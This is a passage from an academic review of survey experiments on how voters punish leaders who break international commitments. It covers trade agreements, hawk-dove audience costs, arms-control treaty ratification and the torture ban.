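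If Chaudoin is right that P shrinks among people with firm views, a pledge of restraint constrains a leader even less than it would if the penalty were constant. The invented hawkish public described earlier prefers action by 20 points. If its firm views halve the 12-point penalty, the leader gains 14 points rather than 8 by breaking the promise. The agreement can change which policy is more popular mainly among people with no settled view, for whom D is likely to be small. These people made up a quarter of the respondents who answered the trade question. If only they reacted, a 14-point drop among them would lower the president's overall approval by 3.5 points.

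That could still decide a close election, but the undecided are also the easiest to win back. The argument that mentioned only "adverse consequences" lowered their approval by 7.6 points, about half as much as the agreement did, although either figure could be far off because there were so few respondents. If an objection with so little content can change their approval, a leader's excuses probably can too.

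Kenyans lived under the same international commitment but wanted different things from it. Their government had accepted the authority of the International Criminal Court in 2005, and in 2011 the court began proceedings against six politicians over violence after the 2007 election. Chaudoin cites a January 2012 poll in which 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the suspects, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. Support was low where the accused were popular. The commitment was the same in both regions, so it can't explain the difference.

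However, voters' views on trade are not always fixed. Guisinger (2019), in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, argues that trade has become so partisan in the United States that people take their opinions on it from their party. A popular leader who breaks an agreement might then persuade supporters that they wanted the barrier all along, which would raise D when the leader needs it. Guisinger also notes that politicians who broke promises to protect industry in the past lost little support at the polls, arguably because the North American Free Trade Agreement got little attention once it had passed. Those were promises of protection rather than restraint, but voters are no more likely to punish a broken promise of restraint if they never hear of it.

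### Why citizens care about agreements at all

People may object to breaking an agreement because they dislike broken promises in general, because they dislike lawbreaking, or because they expect the other country to hit back. Chaudoin tried to separate these motives in another follow-up, with about 470 respondents. Some read an objection that the barrier would violate free trade agreements, followed by one of three consequences. Approval was 68.7 percent with no objection, 57.6 percent when the barrier meant "going back on our word", 56.0 percent when the WTO would rule it illegal, and 55.4 percent when Europe would retaliate against American products.

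Objections based on retaliation, illegality and inconsistency all seem to have an effect, but the experiment can't rank them. The three effects are within about 2 points of each other, and the margin of error for comparing any two is about 13, so the results don't support the draft's conclusion that retaliation and illegality have stronger effects than inconsistency. Fear of retaliation is also an odd kind of penalty for breaking a promise, as Chaudoin recognises, because Europe could respond to a barrier with one of its own even if no agreement existed.

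An earlier experiment found a larger effect. In a 2008 working paper, *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs*, Tomz gave people arguments for and against an embargo on imports from Burma. According to Chaudoin, those who read that the embargo would violate international law were 17 points more likely to oppose it than those who did not. Putnam and Shapiro (2017), in *International Law and Voter Preferences*, add that Tomz tested for the effect among British members of parliament as well as American voters. As with Chaudoin's main result, some of the 17 points may come from reading one more objection of any kind.

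The title of Tomz's paper points to a further motive, concern for the country's reputation. Citizens might want their government to keep an agreement because other countries would otherwise stop making agreements with it. Kim (2019), in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law*, tested whether people expect this, using surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. Both groups read that South Korea had promised the United States, in a security treaty, not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that South Korea had kept this promise when it captured North Korean special forces, and others read that it had broken it. In the scenario, the two countries were now considering a new agreement to protect historical monuments in wartime. Kim asked the Americans how likely South Korea was to honour the new agreement, and the South Koreans how likely Americans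 were to believe that it would.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the breach lowered the Americans' trust by 23.3 points and the trust South Koreans expected from Americans by 12.6. Respondents answered on a seven-step scale, where one step equals about 17 points, so the South Korean drop was about three-quarters of a step. Kim warns against comparing the two drops directly because the questions were in different languages.

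Kim then kept the breach constant and changed the subject of the new agreement. Americans trusted South Korea 4.7 points more on monuments than on prisoners, and another 10 points more on tariffs. South Koreans expected Americans to trust them 5.9 points more on monuments than on prisoners, but hardly any more than that on tariffs. "We already lost their trust," one wrote. Citizens seem to overestimate how far the damage from a breach will spread. If so, they may press their government to keep its word to protect a reputation that is not really in danger. But Kim did not ask about a tariff agreement after South Korea had kept its word, so Americans may simply trust countries more on tariffs.

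Kim presents these beliefs as a reason why the public demands compliance, but the experiment measured the beliefs without asking South Koreans what they wanted their government to do or how they would judge a leader who broke the treaty. People's beliefs can differ from what they want or how they judge leaders, as they did for many respondents in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Chilton and Linos describe a study by Chilton that looked for a link between the two and did not find it. Americans who learned that solitary confinement violated treaties became less supportive of it, but apparently not because they thought honouring commitments was important. South Koreans may also worry more than most other publics about what Americans think, since they depend on the United States for their defence.

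### Whether the result carries over to security

A cheap bracket matters much less than a war or a new weapon. If firm preferences do reduce the penalty for breaking a promise, the penalty should be smallest where voters care most. Putnam and Shapiro found something similar in 2007 when they asked 2,724 Americans about punishing Myanmar for forced labour. Learning that the practice broke international law increased support for punishment, but only if the abuses were not too severe and punishing them would not harm American strategic interests. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned another country's breach. Some security promises also deal with weapons that most voters have never thought about. More people would be undecided about these than about trade, so the promise might count for more.

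Trade also has unusually visible losers. The president's restraint would hurt Arena's workers, while the benefits of free trade are spread thinly over everyone who uses a building. When a country holds back on a weapon, its own arms makers also lose contracts, but the greater harm is the risk of falling behind a rival. The whole population bears that risk, and it is easy to dismiss in quiet times, so a survey taken then would underestimate D.

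Voters also need to find out that a promise has been broken. In Chaudoin's story, analysts announce the violation and the WTO is ready to rule on it. Chaudoin points out that real trade barriers are often obscure, whereas anyone can see that a country has gone to war. In this respect, voters can enforce a promise to stay out of a war more easily than a trade agreement. It is harder for them to enforce a promise not to build something in a laboratory, unless inspectors or leaks expose the breach.

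Results on threats are another reason for caution in generalizing between trade and security. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) described a hypothetical president who threatened another country with tariffs and then either imposed them or backed down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay for the tariffs. In experiments on military threats, a president who backs down usually loses approval. If consistency matters less in trade, Chaudoin's results may understate the penalty for breaking a security promise.

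In a single experiment, Morse and Pratt (2022, *Strategies of Contestation*) showed a nationally representative sample of Americans violations of the rules on trade, torture and chemical weapons, along with defences in which the government apologised, shifted the blame or attacked the rules themselves. In all three areas, the defences won back some support but did not fully repair the government's image, and different defences appealed to different voters.

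Morse and Pratt argue that a leader whose supporters distrust international institutions may even want to draw attention to a breach. When the WTO ruled in China's favour in September 2020, Trump administration officials criticised the organisation and used the ruling to advertise their support for American workers. Voters learn from an official finding of breach that their government has broken its word, but the leader can also use the finding to take credit for the trade barrier among voters who wanted it.

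## Whether hawkish and dovish citizens punish different things

In the trade experiments, protectionists and free traders wanted different things from the same agreement. The closest equivalent in security policy is the division between hawks and doves, with hawks more willing to rely on military force. If the two groups object to different things when a leader says one thing and does another, a promise of restraint may constrain a leader who depends on doves much more than one who depends on hawks.

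### Splitting the audience cost in two

The audience cost is usually measured as the gap in approval between a president who stayed out and one who threatened force but did not use it. This gap combines the penalty for bluffing with any dislike of the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the two by adding a president who threatened force and then used it. They measured the belligerence cost as the gap in approval between the president who stayed out and the one who followed through, and the inconsistency cost as the gap between the one who followed through and the one who bluffed. These two costs add up to the usual audience cost.

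About 940 Americans read one of the three stories and rated the president on a seven-point scale. Belligerence lowered approval by 0.56 points and inconsistency by 0.80, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. So roughly 40 percent of the measured audience cost came from belligerence rather than from breaking a commitment. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that doves punished belligerence while hawks rewarded it.

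These figures come from *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, which repeated the experiment and three others from international relations with online samples of about 21,000 people in total across seven democracies. Negative numbers in the table are losses of approval.

| Sample | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Whole audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (United States) | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
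| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| All seven countries | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

Leaders lost approval for bluffing in every country. The belligerence cost was much less stable. Its average was indistinguishable from zero, and in the United States a loss of 0.56 had become a gain of 0.38. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* suggests that the war in Ukraine may have made Americans more supportive of helping a country that a neighbour had invaded.

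That explanation points to a problem with the labels. The president in the "belligerence" comparison both threatens force and goes to war, so the result reflects how much people want the war as well as how they feel about threats. The "inconsistency" comparison has the same problem, since one president fights and the other doesn't. A public that wants the war will rate the president who fought above the bluffer even if nobody cares about consistency. The table fits this suspicion, since the more a country liked the president who fought, the larger its inconsistency cost tended to be (the correlation between the two columns is −0.96 across the seven countries).

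*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* measured hawkishness on a scale from 1 to 5. It estimated that the most dovish people rated the president who fought 0.46 points below the one who stayed out, while the most hawkish rated the one who fought 0.90 points higher. The inconsistency cost, or the penalty for breaking one's word, rose from 0.39 points among the most dovish to 1.35 among the most hawkish. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the most hawkish people care more than three times as much as the most dovish about whether leaders keep their word.

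But the difference between hawks and doves almost disappears in the last column of the table, which compares two presidents who both kept the troops at home. Each step up the hawkishness scale changed the audience cost by about 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The exceptions were Germany, where hawks punished the bluff less than doves did, and Israel, where they punished it more. Hawks may mind inconsistency more, while doves make up the difference by punishing the threat. Or the two groups may dislike a bluff equally and disagree only about whether to fight.

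Levy and colleagues' experiment had the same three groups among its six, so we can split its 22-point penalty for bluffing in the same way. The president who carried out a threat was 2 points more popular than the one who stayed out and 24 points more popular than the one who bluffed. This suggests that the president lost no support for belligerence, and again shows how much the split depends on what a particular sample thinks of a particular war.

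### Whether hawks want consistency or firmness

In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer used survey experiments and automated text analysis. They found that the public cares about the country's reputation, but people mean different things by it. Hawks worry that inconsistency will damage it, while doves worry just as much about a reputation for belligerence and for meddling in other countries' affairs.

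Doves, then, think a president who goes to war after promising peace damages the country's reputation by being belligerent, and perhaps also by being unreliable. Hawks may think the country broke its word but looked strong. This difference could explain why Levy and colleagues found little overall damage to reputation when a president broke a promise to stay out. Some respondents may have thought the country's reputation had suffered, and others that it had improved.

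Although hawks worry most about inconsistency, they may not be the strictest enforcers of a promise of peace. In experiments on threats, a president must fight to keep a threat, so a hawk who prefers the consistent president may value kept promises or may simply value firmness. A promise of peace separates these two motives, because the president can keep it only by staying out of the conflict.

The answer would determine whether a promise of restraint binds a leader with hawkish supporters. The hypothetical hawkish public described earlier prefers action by 20 points. If these voters care only about firmness, the promise penalty (P) is zero and the leader gains 20 points by breaking the promise. The leader does better to keep it only if voters take off more than 20 points for breaking it.

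Hawks may also dislike the promise itself, much as doves dislike a threat. Suppose they take 6 points off any president who rules out force, whatever happens next. A president who later fights and one who stays out both lose 6 points, so P rises by 6, the reward for keeping the promise (K) falls by 6, and the net gain from breaking it, D − P − K, does not change. An experiment that included only presidents who went to war would show a 6-point penalty for a broken promise among hawks, even though these voters would give the president no reason to keep it.

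### The argument that voters punish disappointing outcomes

Nomikos and Sambanis think that inconsistency and belligerence both matter less than whether the leader gets the result voters want. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), they call the approval lost by failing at this an "incompetence cost" and find that it makes up the larger part of the audience cost. They use "competent" to mean achieving the outcome that the audience prefers or the one it expected. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Nomikos reports that incompetence lowers approval by 28 percent, far more than inconsistency does.

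Nomikos and Sambanis argue that this can explain the usual result, even though voters might seem to have equal reason to be disappointed in a president who bluffs and one who stays out, since both leave the invader alone. They say respondents fill in what the story leaves out, so the two groups judge different situations. People who read that the president stayed out may assume that intervention would have failed, while people who read that the president made a threat and dropped it may assume that a good opportunity was lost, or that the president had learned something about the enemy.

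To control these guesses, the researchers told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents expected success, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so a president who bluffed lost less by comparison. The size of the audience cost therefore depended on the advisers' forecast, which most experiments omit.

Levy and colleagues' respondents also had to guess how the war would go. Some of the 12-point penalty for breaking a promise of peace may come from people who took the change of course as a sign of incompetence and expected the war to go badly. The share calling the president incompetent was 8 points higher after the broken promise, so even if all of those people withdrew approval for that reason, roughly 4 of the 12 points would remain. The real contribution is probably smaller than 8 points, since people who already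 disapprove of a president also tend to call the president incompetent. This objection is more serious for the penalty for bluffing, where the share calling the president incompetent was more than 30 points higher.

If disappointment with the outcome accounts for most of the penalty, a promise of restraint does little to constrain a leader. A leader who expects a quick success has little to fear from breaking the promise, and one who expects failure already has a good reason not to act.

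An experiment could settle both this dispute and the one about hawks. Researchers would first ask respondents about the use of force, then present a story using the four combinations of words and actions that separate D, P and K. Every respondent would learn what the Pentagon expected and how the crisis ended, and researchers would randomize the ending. Voters would be punishing the broken promise if P were the same after victory and defeat, but the result if P appeared only after defeat. If hawks punished bluffs but their P was close to zero, they would be showing a preference for firmness.

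Such a study would need about 3,100 people, with 780 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the promise penalties of hawks and doves. Measuring K would take about 3,100 more, and testing whether the penalty depends on the outcome would require still more people.

### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

Leaders also have reputations as hawks or doves, which affect how voters receive an act of restraint. Richard Nixon, a hawkish president, opened relations with communist China in 1972, and the saying "It takes a Nixon to go to China" has come to mean that hawks can conciliate a rival with less political damage than doves can.

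The logic is that voters know less than the president about whether a rival can be trusted, so they judge a peace overture by who makes it. Suppose voters think an overture is equally likely to be a good idea or a mistake. A dove would make all of the good overtures and 80 percent of the mistaken ones, while a hawk would make 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the mistaken ones. Voters should then put the chance that an overture is a good idea at 56 percent if a dove makes it and 86 percent if a hawk does.

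Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this with survey experiments on Americans and found that hawkish presidents had an advantage at home when they conciliated a rival. Because such a move is out of character, it reassures voters that the policy is sound and that the president is more moderate than they had thought. The researchers assigned the president's reputation, so their comparison avoids a problem with the historical record, where doves may make overtures only when the politics look unusually safe.

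The advantage probably extends to keeping a promise of restraint, although this is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it. When a hawkish president holds back after a rival's provocation, voters may assume there is a good reason, whereas they may attribute the same decision by a dove to a dove's usual reluctance to fight. D would then rise less for the hawk, making the promise easier to keep. But voters may also punish a hawk less for breaking the promise, because they expected a hawk to do so.

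### How the rival's public responds

An offer of restraint also has to persuade the other side, and a hawkish reputation can make that harder. The same researchers ran two experiments in April and May 2021 on how Americans respond to such an offer from a foreign leader, with 2,389 respondents in one and 2,186 in the other. Respondents read about a fictional Russian leader in 2027 who had a reputation for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions. The leader closed some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic and offered to consider closing more. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more bases there, keep the same number or close some.

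The United States had nine bases and Russia seven in one experiment, and the United States had seven and Russia nine in the other. The Russian leader closed either one base or all but two.

| Starting position and gesture | Bases left, Russia and US | Would close American bases | Effect of a dovish Russian leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ahead, Russia closes one | 6 and 9 | 37% | +16 points |
| US ahead, Russia closes five | 2 and 9 | 45% | +12 points |
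| US behind, Russia closes one | 8 and 7 | 18% | +3 points |
| US behind, Russia closes seven | 2 and 7 | 44% | +6 points |

Dovish leaders got a better response than hawkish ones for identical gestures, except when the gesture left Russia ahead, where the 3-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected that a large enough sacrifice would prove a hawk's sincerity and close the gap. But the gap did not shrink significantly in either experiment, even when the Russian leader gave up most of the country's Arctic bases.

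Support for reciprocating depended only partly on whether people believed the Russian leader. After the smallest gesture, respondents in both experiments were 31 points more likely to think that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. Those who thought the leader sincere were 16 points more likely to support closing American bases when the United States was ahead, but only 5 points more likely when it was behind. Even Americans who trusted the leader didn't want to give up bases from a position of weakness. The military balance made more difference than the leader's reputation. When the United States started behind, the larger gesture raised support for reciprocating by 26 points.

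The leader who can most easily persuade voters at home to accept restraint may therefore be the one foreigners trust least. The researchers suggest that the best pairing may be a hawk in the country where domestic opposition to peace is strong and a dove where it is weak, and they offer Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as an example. However, their experiments covered only one public's reaction to one rival. The leader they described had also already closed bases, and a promise of restraint alone would presumably persuade fewer people.

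### What dovish presidents pay for arms control

Doves do sometimes get arms limits through, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, ask what it costs them. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply. Their model shows why this hurts doves. Let m be the share of national resources that a country spends on its military, and f the share that its rival spends. A politician's satisfaction is

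(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two states compete over. A more hawkish politician cares more about that competition and so has a higher g.

In a hypothetical example, both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. A rival that cheats keeps spending 0.2.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
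|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.8) | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove (g = 0.45) | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

The hawk prefers the treaty only if the rival will comply, so senators can infer from the hawk's signature that the treaty is safe. Senators cannot infer this from the dove's signature, because the dove wants to cut military spending anyway and prefers the treaty even if the rival will cheat. They may therefore reject a treaty that they would have accepted from a hawk.

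A dove can close this gap with the help of a senator who specialises in defence, knows what the president knows, and would never support an unsafe treaty. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues or to belong to the other party, and they can demand concessions in return for their endorsement. Suppose an informed senator has the same preferences as the hawk in the table and also gains 0.15 from denying the president a victory. The senator then needs a concession worth at least 0.05 to endorse the treaty if the rival will comply, and at least 0.18 if the rival will cheat. The other senators can see the concession, so they can tell from its size whether the treaty is safe. An endorsement can therefore be informative even when everyone knows that the president made a concession to get it.

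The concession is usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, because a senator who accepted an unrelated favour could hardly argue that the treaty was good for national security. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concession a ratification premium. Because of it, a dove's arms treaty may reduce the country's total military effort by less than the treaty's headline numbers.

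Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all nine with at least 87 votes. Democratic presidents signed six, and the Senate approved four. One of those four, New START in 2010, passed by only 71 votes to 26. With so few treaties, the difference in success rates could be due to chance, and the Senate voted on three of them under a president from a different party than the one who signed. Kreps and colleagues therefore rely on case studies of the bargaining.

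In 1972 Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union, together known as SALT I. One froze the construction of new missile launchers. The other, a treaty limiting missile defences, passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. Nixon did promise the military new submarines and bombers, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway.

Jimmy Carter had a harder time with the next agreement, SALT II. He had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. After two hawkish senators turned him down, his best hope of an endorsement was Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months and then announced an increase of about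 4 percent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

Kreps and colleagues believe that Carter came close to ratification, and they cite a historian's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty in a vote in the second half of August. Their own account leaves room for doubt, because Carter had not yet met Nunn's demands in August. Thirty-four votes would have been enough to defeat the treaty, and five days after the December announcement Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter to complain that America's military position was slipping.

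The comparison after the Cold War is cleaner because the two treaties had similar terms. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, while Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. But Republican senators may have demanded more from Obama because he was a Democrat rather than because they doubted his judgement of Russia. Kreps and colleagues concede that the two motives are hard to tell apart, since in their model a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator who doesn't.

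Voters had little part in this bargaining. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. The concessions needed to ratify the treaty depended on a few well-informed senators, and most of the public would have struggled to say what the president had promised not to do.

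## The torture ban: whether legal prohibitions move public opinion

Most Americans have some view on torture, though few could have said what New START limited. The Convention Against Torture, a United Nations treaty that the United States signed in 1988 and ratified in 1994, commits its members not to torture people or hand them over to countries that are likely to torture them. A treaty like this might constrain a leader even if voters don't care about consistency, because someone who learns that governments have agreed to outlaw a practice may decide that it is wrong. D, the voters' preference for acting over refraining, would then fall before any leader had broken a promise.

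### Telling Americans that torture breaks a treaty

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, tested whether legal prohibitions change public opinion. In late 2008, a national sample of 2,817 Americans read about American officials who wanted to use interrogation methods that would cause captured fighters "severe pain or suffering". Half of them also read that this would violate treaties the United States had signed. Support for torture was 38 percent among people who read about the treaties and 44 percent among those who didn't, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about 4 points.

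Chilton and Linos find the drop notable because people's opinions on torture tend to be fairly settled. If firm views made people unresponsive to legal arguments, as Chaudoin suspects they do on trade, such arguments should have difficulty changing opinions on torture.

Wallace also varied the type of prisoner and whether the enemy was torturing Americans, so the 6 points are an average over several situations. The effect of the treaties also depended on respondents' political ideology. But several other American experiments found that international law produced large shifts in opinion among Republicans. Chilton and Linos note that this surprised scholars who had assumed that support for international law came mainly from Democrats.

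In a further experiment with 6,101 respondents, Wallace varied whether the agreement was legally binding, whether it defined exactly what it forbade, and whether it gave an outside body the job of enforcing it. Precise rules moved opinion against torture by 8 points and outside enforcement by 5, though the gap between the two effects could easily be chance. Whether the agreement was formally binding made little difference.

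This is awkward for governments that spend years turning a political declaration into a treaty. A clear text and an outside enforcer may do more to win over the public than legal status does. Precision may help because it leaves leaders fewer excuses. A president can say that a painful interrogation does not amount to "torture", as Lincoln did with "invasion", but will find this harder if the agreement lists the methods it forbids.

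Other research also suggests that a norm can persuade people without binding anyone. In Linos's surveys of American adults, a recommendation from the United Nations raised support for universal health insurance by 24 points and for paid maternity leave by 27. These effects are much larger than Wallace's, but the comparison favors the recommendation, because a recommendation gives people a reason to think that the policy works, whereas a ban on torture isn't evidence of whether torture works.

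### A later experiment that found almost nothing

In October 2014, Chilton and Versteeg asked 2,159 American adults about torture in an experiment modelled closely on Wallace's. They published it in 2016 as *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture*. Some respondents read that torture would violate international law, others that it would violate the American constitution, and others that it would violate both. The rest read nothing about the law.

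| Legal information | Support for torture |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| International law | 49.2% |
| Constitution | 46.5% |
| Both | 50.2% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and they do not form a sensible pattern. If each kind of law reduced support, people who read about both should have been the least supportive, but they were only 1 point below people who read about neither.

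Each group had about 540 people, so the margin of error for comparing any two groups is 6 points. International law could therefore have lowered support by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 4, a range that includes the 6-point drop Wallace found. An experiment of this size would miss a true 6-point effect about half the time. Wallace's estimate and this one differ by about 4 points, with a margin of error of 7, so the two results are not clearly different.

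Chilton and Versteeg warn against comparing the results directly, because they used a different scenario nearly six years later. The scenario can affect how much people support torture, and someone who thinks torture might save many lives may care less about a treaty. Timing could also matter if new threats or events in the news made torture look more or less necessary. Support among people who read nothing about the law was 7 points higher in the later study, but the figures can't show whether the scenario or the timing caused the difference.

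As in the trade experiment, respondents in both studies may already have known about the commitment. If half of them knew about the ban and had already taken it into account, a 12-point effect on people hearing about it for the first time would show up as 6 points. Chilton and Versteeg call their experiment a hard test for this reason. But prior knowledge can explain the difference between the studies only if more people knew about the ban in 2014 than in 2008, and Americans had been arguing about the treatment of prisoners since at least 2004, when photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public.

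Soldiers learn about the laws of war in training, so veterans offer a rough check on whether information about the law affects people who already know it. In a 2014 article, Wallace found that information about international law reduced civilian support for torture by 5 points but had no significant effect on veterans. Chilton and Linos suggest that the veterans already knew this information. But when veterans read about an agreement with precise rules, their support shifted by 6 points, about as much as civilians' did. They may have known that a ban existed without remembering what it covered, or the first experiment may have included too few veterans to detect a change.

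In the 2014 experiment on solitary confinement, Chilton used a different kind of control group to test whether people were reacting to the law or just to talk of human rights. This group read about human rights in general, with no mention of a treaty. Support for solitary confinement was still 4 points lower among respondents who read that it violated treaties the United States had signed. Hearing about a legal ban therefore probably has a real but modest effect on Americans, perhaps around 5 points, and a smaller one on those who already know about the ban.

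### Opposing torture and punishing a president who allows it

Both torture experiments measured support for torture, not approval of a president who had broken a promise. A respondent could oppose torture and still think well of a president who authorised it after an attack, or support it and think less of a president who had sworn never to use it. The results therefore help show whether a legal ban shifts D, but they provide little evidence about the promise penalty, P.

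The Reagan administration signed the Convention Against Torture, so a later president who violated it would also be breaking a predecessor's promise. Voters might reasonably see that as less of a personal failing than breaking a promise the president made in the last campaign.

Chilton's experiment on solitary confinement found no sign that respondents opposed the practice because it would break a promise, though a person could oppose torture for that reason. Respondents who read about the treaties were more likely to think that solitary confinement fell short of international standards, which suggests that treaties change minds by showing people what other countries consider acceptable.

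Even a small change in opinion can matter when support is near 50 percent. Suppose everyone who supports torture would approve of a president who uses it, and everyone else would approve of one who refrains. In Wallace's survey, 44 percent would then approve of torture and 56 percent of restraint, so D is −12. Learning about the treaties lowers D to −24. The change in D is twice the change in support because each person who changes sides lowers approval of one option and raises approval of the other.

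On the same assumption, D in Chilton and Versteeg's survey falls from about +2 to about −2 when people learn about international law. Such a change would make restraint the more popular choice, even though the drop in support was too small to be statistically significant. In Wallace's survey, restraint was already more popular, so the treaties only reinforced that preference. Some real voters have no opinion and many judge a president on other matters, but the example shows why the same treaty can change which choice is more popular in one year but not in another.

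An effect on D might also fade. In *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* (2019), Wallace points out that these experiments give people one piece of information in an invented story and measure their reaction almost at once. The surveys themselves might also affect how people think about such acts, a possibility that Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen set out to test in *Breaking Bad*.

### Whether restraint depends on the enemy

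The laws of war forbid an army to abuse its prisoners even if the enemy abuses prisoners too. Citizens might accept the rule as unconditional, in which case learning about it would make them oppose abuse whatever the enemy did. Or they might see it as a bargain that lapses when the other side breaks it.

Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms*, tested these possibilities with survey experiments on Americans and found that they treat the rule as reciprocal. Their views on how to treat prisoners depended on the enemy's behaviour, especially among people who believed that the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. Many of them seem to have understood the commitment as binding only while both sides kept it.

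The last finding is less secure than the first, because people who believe their country has a legal commitment may differ from others in many ways. For instance, they may follow the news more closely and so know more about how past enemies behaved.

Earlier experiments had found no sign that the enemy's conduct mattered. Chu attributes this to control groups that were told nothing about the enemy and could make their own assumptions. Suppose 50 percent of people support abuse when the enemy abuses prisoners and 35 percent support it when the enemy treats them well, a difference of 15 points. If four in five people in the control group assume that the enemy is abusive, 47 percent of that group will support abuse. A researcher who compares this group with people told that the enemy is abusive will find a difference of only 3 points and probably conclude that reciprocity doesn't matter.

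In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton (2015) studied arguments for restraint in combat. A poster, *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, describes the scenario used in what seems to be an earlier version of the study. In it, rebels in a country allied with the United States march on the capital, and the American president orders airstrikes against them. After taking casualties, the rebels shelter in civilians' homes, where American forces cannot tell them apart from the residents. Respondents then read what the president decided to do.

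Chilton and Linos report that the published experiment recruited 1,813 people through Mechanical Turk. An argument based on the laws of war moved opinion towards restraint by 12 points. Adding a moral argument had no further effect, but adding that the other side had committed to the same rules brought the total to 16 points. Chilton concludes that the results give qualified support to the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

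"Qualified" is the right word because the legal argument alone, without any mention of reciprocity, produced three-quarters of the shift. The other 4 points could be chance, since comparing these arguments required at least four groups, and groups of that size have a margin of error of more than 6 points. Respondents who read only the legal argument may also have assumed that the same law bound the enemy. Chu's finding bears more directly on the point, because an enemy's promise to follow the rules is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the behaviour itself.

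If voters see restraint as a bargain, a promise can quickly stop restraining a leader. Suppose voters prefer humane treatment by 5 points while the enemy also treats its prisoners well (D = −5), and would penalize a broken promise by 12 points (P = 12). The leader would lose 17 points by breaking it. If the enemy then starts torturing captured soldiers and voters come to prefer retaliation by 15 points, the leader gains 3 points by breaking the promise, even with the same penalty. The penalty may also shrink, since people who think the enemy has already cancelled the bargain will not see much of a breach. If P falls to 4, the leader gains 11 points.

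Reciprocity can also help keep a promise. A government that mistreats prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk, and voters who understand this have a selfish reason to want restraint. This doesn't apply when a government tortures its own citizens. As Chilton and Linos point out, a country can easily answer a tariff with a tariff, but it could hardly punish another government for torture by torturing its own citizens. Under an arms limit, each side can likewise answer the other's breach by building the same weapon, so the rival's conduct probably matters more to public support for an arms limit than to support for a ban on torture at home.

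### How governments escape blame

A government that breaks the torture ban can still argue about what it did. The George W. Bush administration reinterpreted the rules on torture to call its treatment of suspected terrorists lawful, but it blamed the abuse at Abu Ghraib on "a few American troops who dishonored our country". After criticism at home over a 2001 violation of the ban, Sweden's government took responsibility, apologised and compensated the victims. Morse and Pratt (2019) compare Sweden's case with Israel's and argue that a country's reputation for keeping such rules results from a political contest over how to describe its conduct.

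Their later experiment on broken agreements, introduced in the section on trade, tested such defences on 2,529 Americans in May 2020. In the torture version, set in 2025, the American government had handed a person over to a country that then tortured that person, and a panel of experts ruled that this violated the Convention Against Torture. Some respondents read nothing about the government's reaction. Others read that it had apologised or promised to follow the rules more closely, had dismissed a low-level official who ignored its policy, or had rejected the criticism, saying either that American interests came first or that the experts had no right to judge the United States.

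All three kinds of defence increased the share of respondents who said they would vote for the government, but in different ways. After an apology or a promise to do better, the share who expected further violations fell from over 60 percent to 45 percent. Attacking the rules made people think further violations more likely, but it also strengthened their belief that the government looks after its citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Blaming an official slightly improved every aspect of the government's image, including competence. Morse and Pratt had expected its image for competence to suffer, since the government had admitted that it could not control its staff.

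Supporters' views affect which defence a leader will choose. Thinking the government honest or law-abiding was less strongly associated with voting for it among hawks than among doves, so an apology helps a leader less if they depend on hawks. Morse and Pratt could not randomly assign people's hawkishness or their impressions of the government, and they present this pattern as a correlation.

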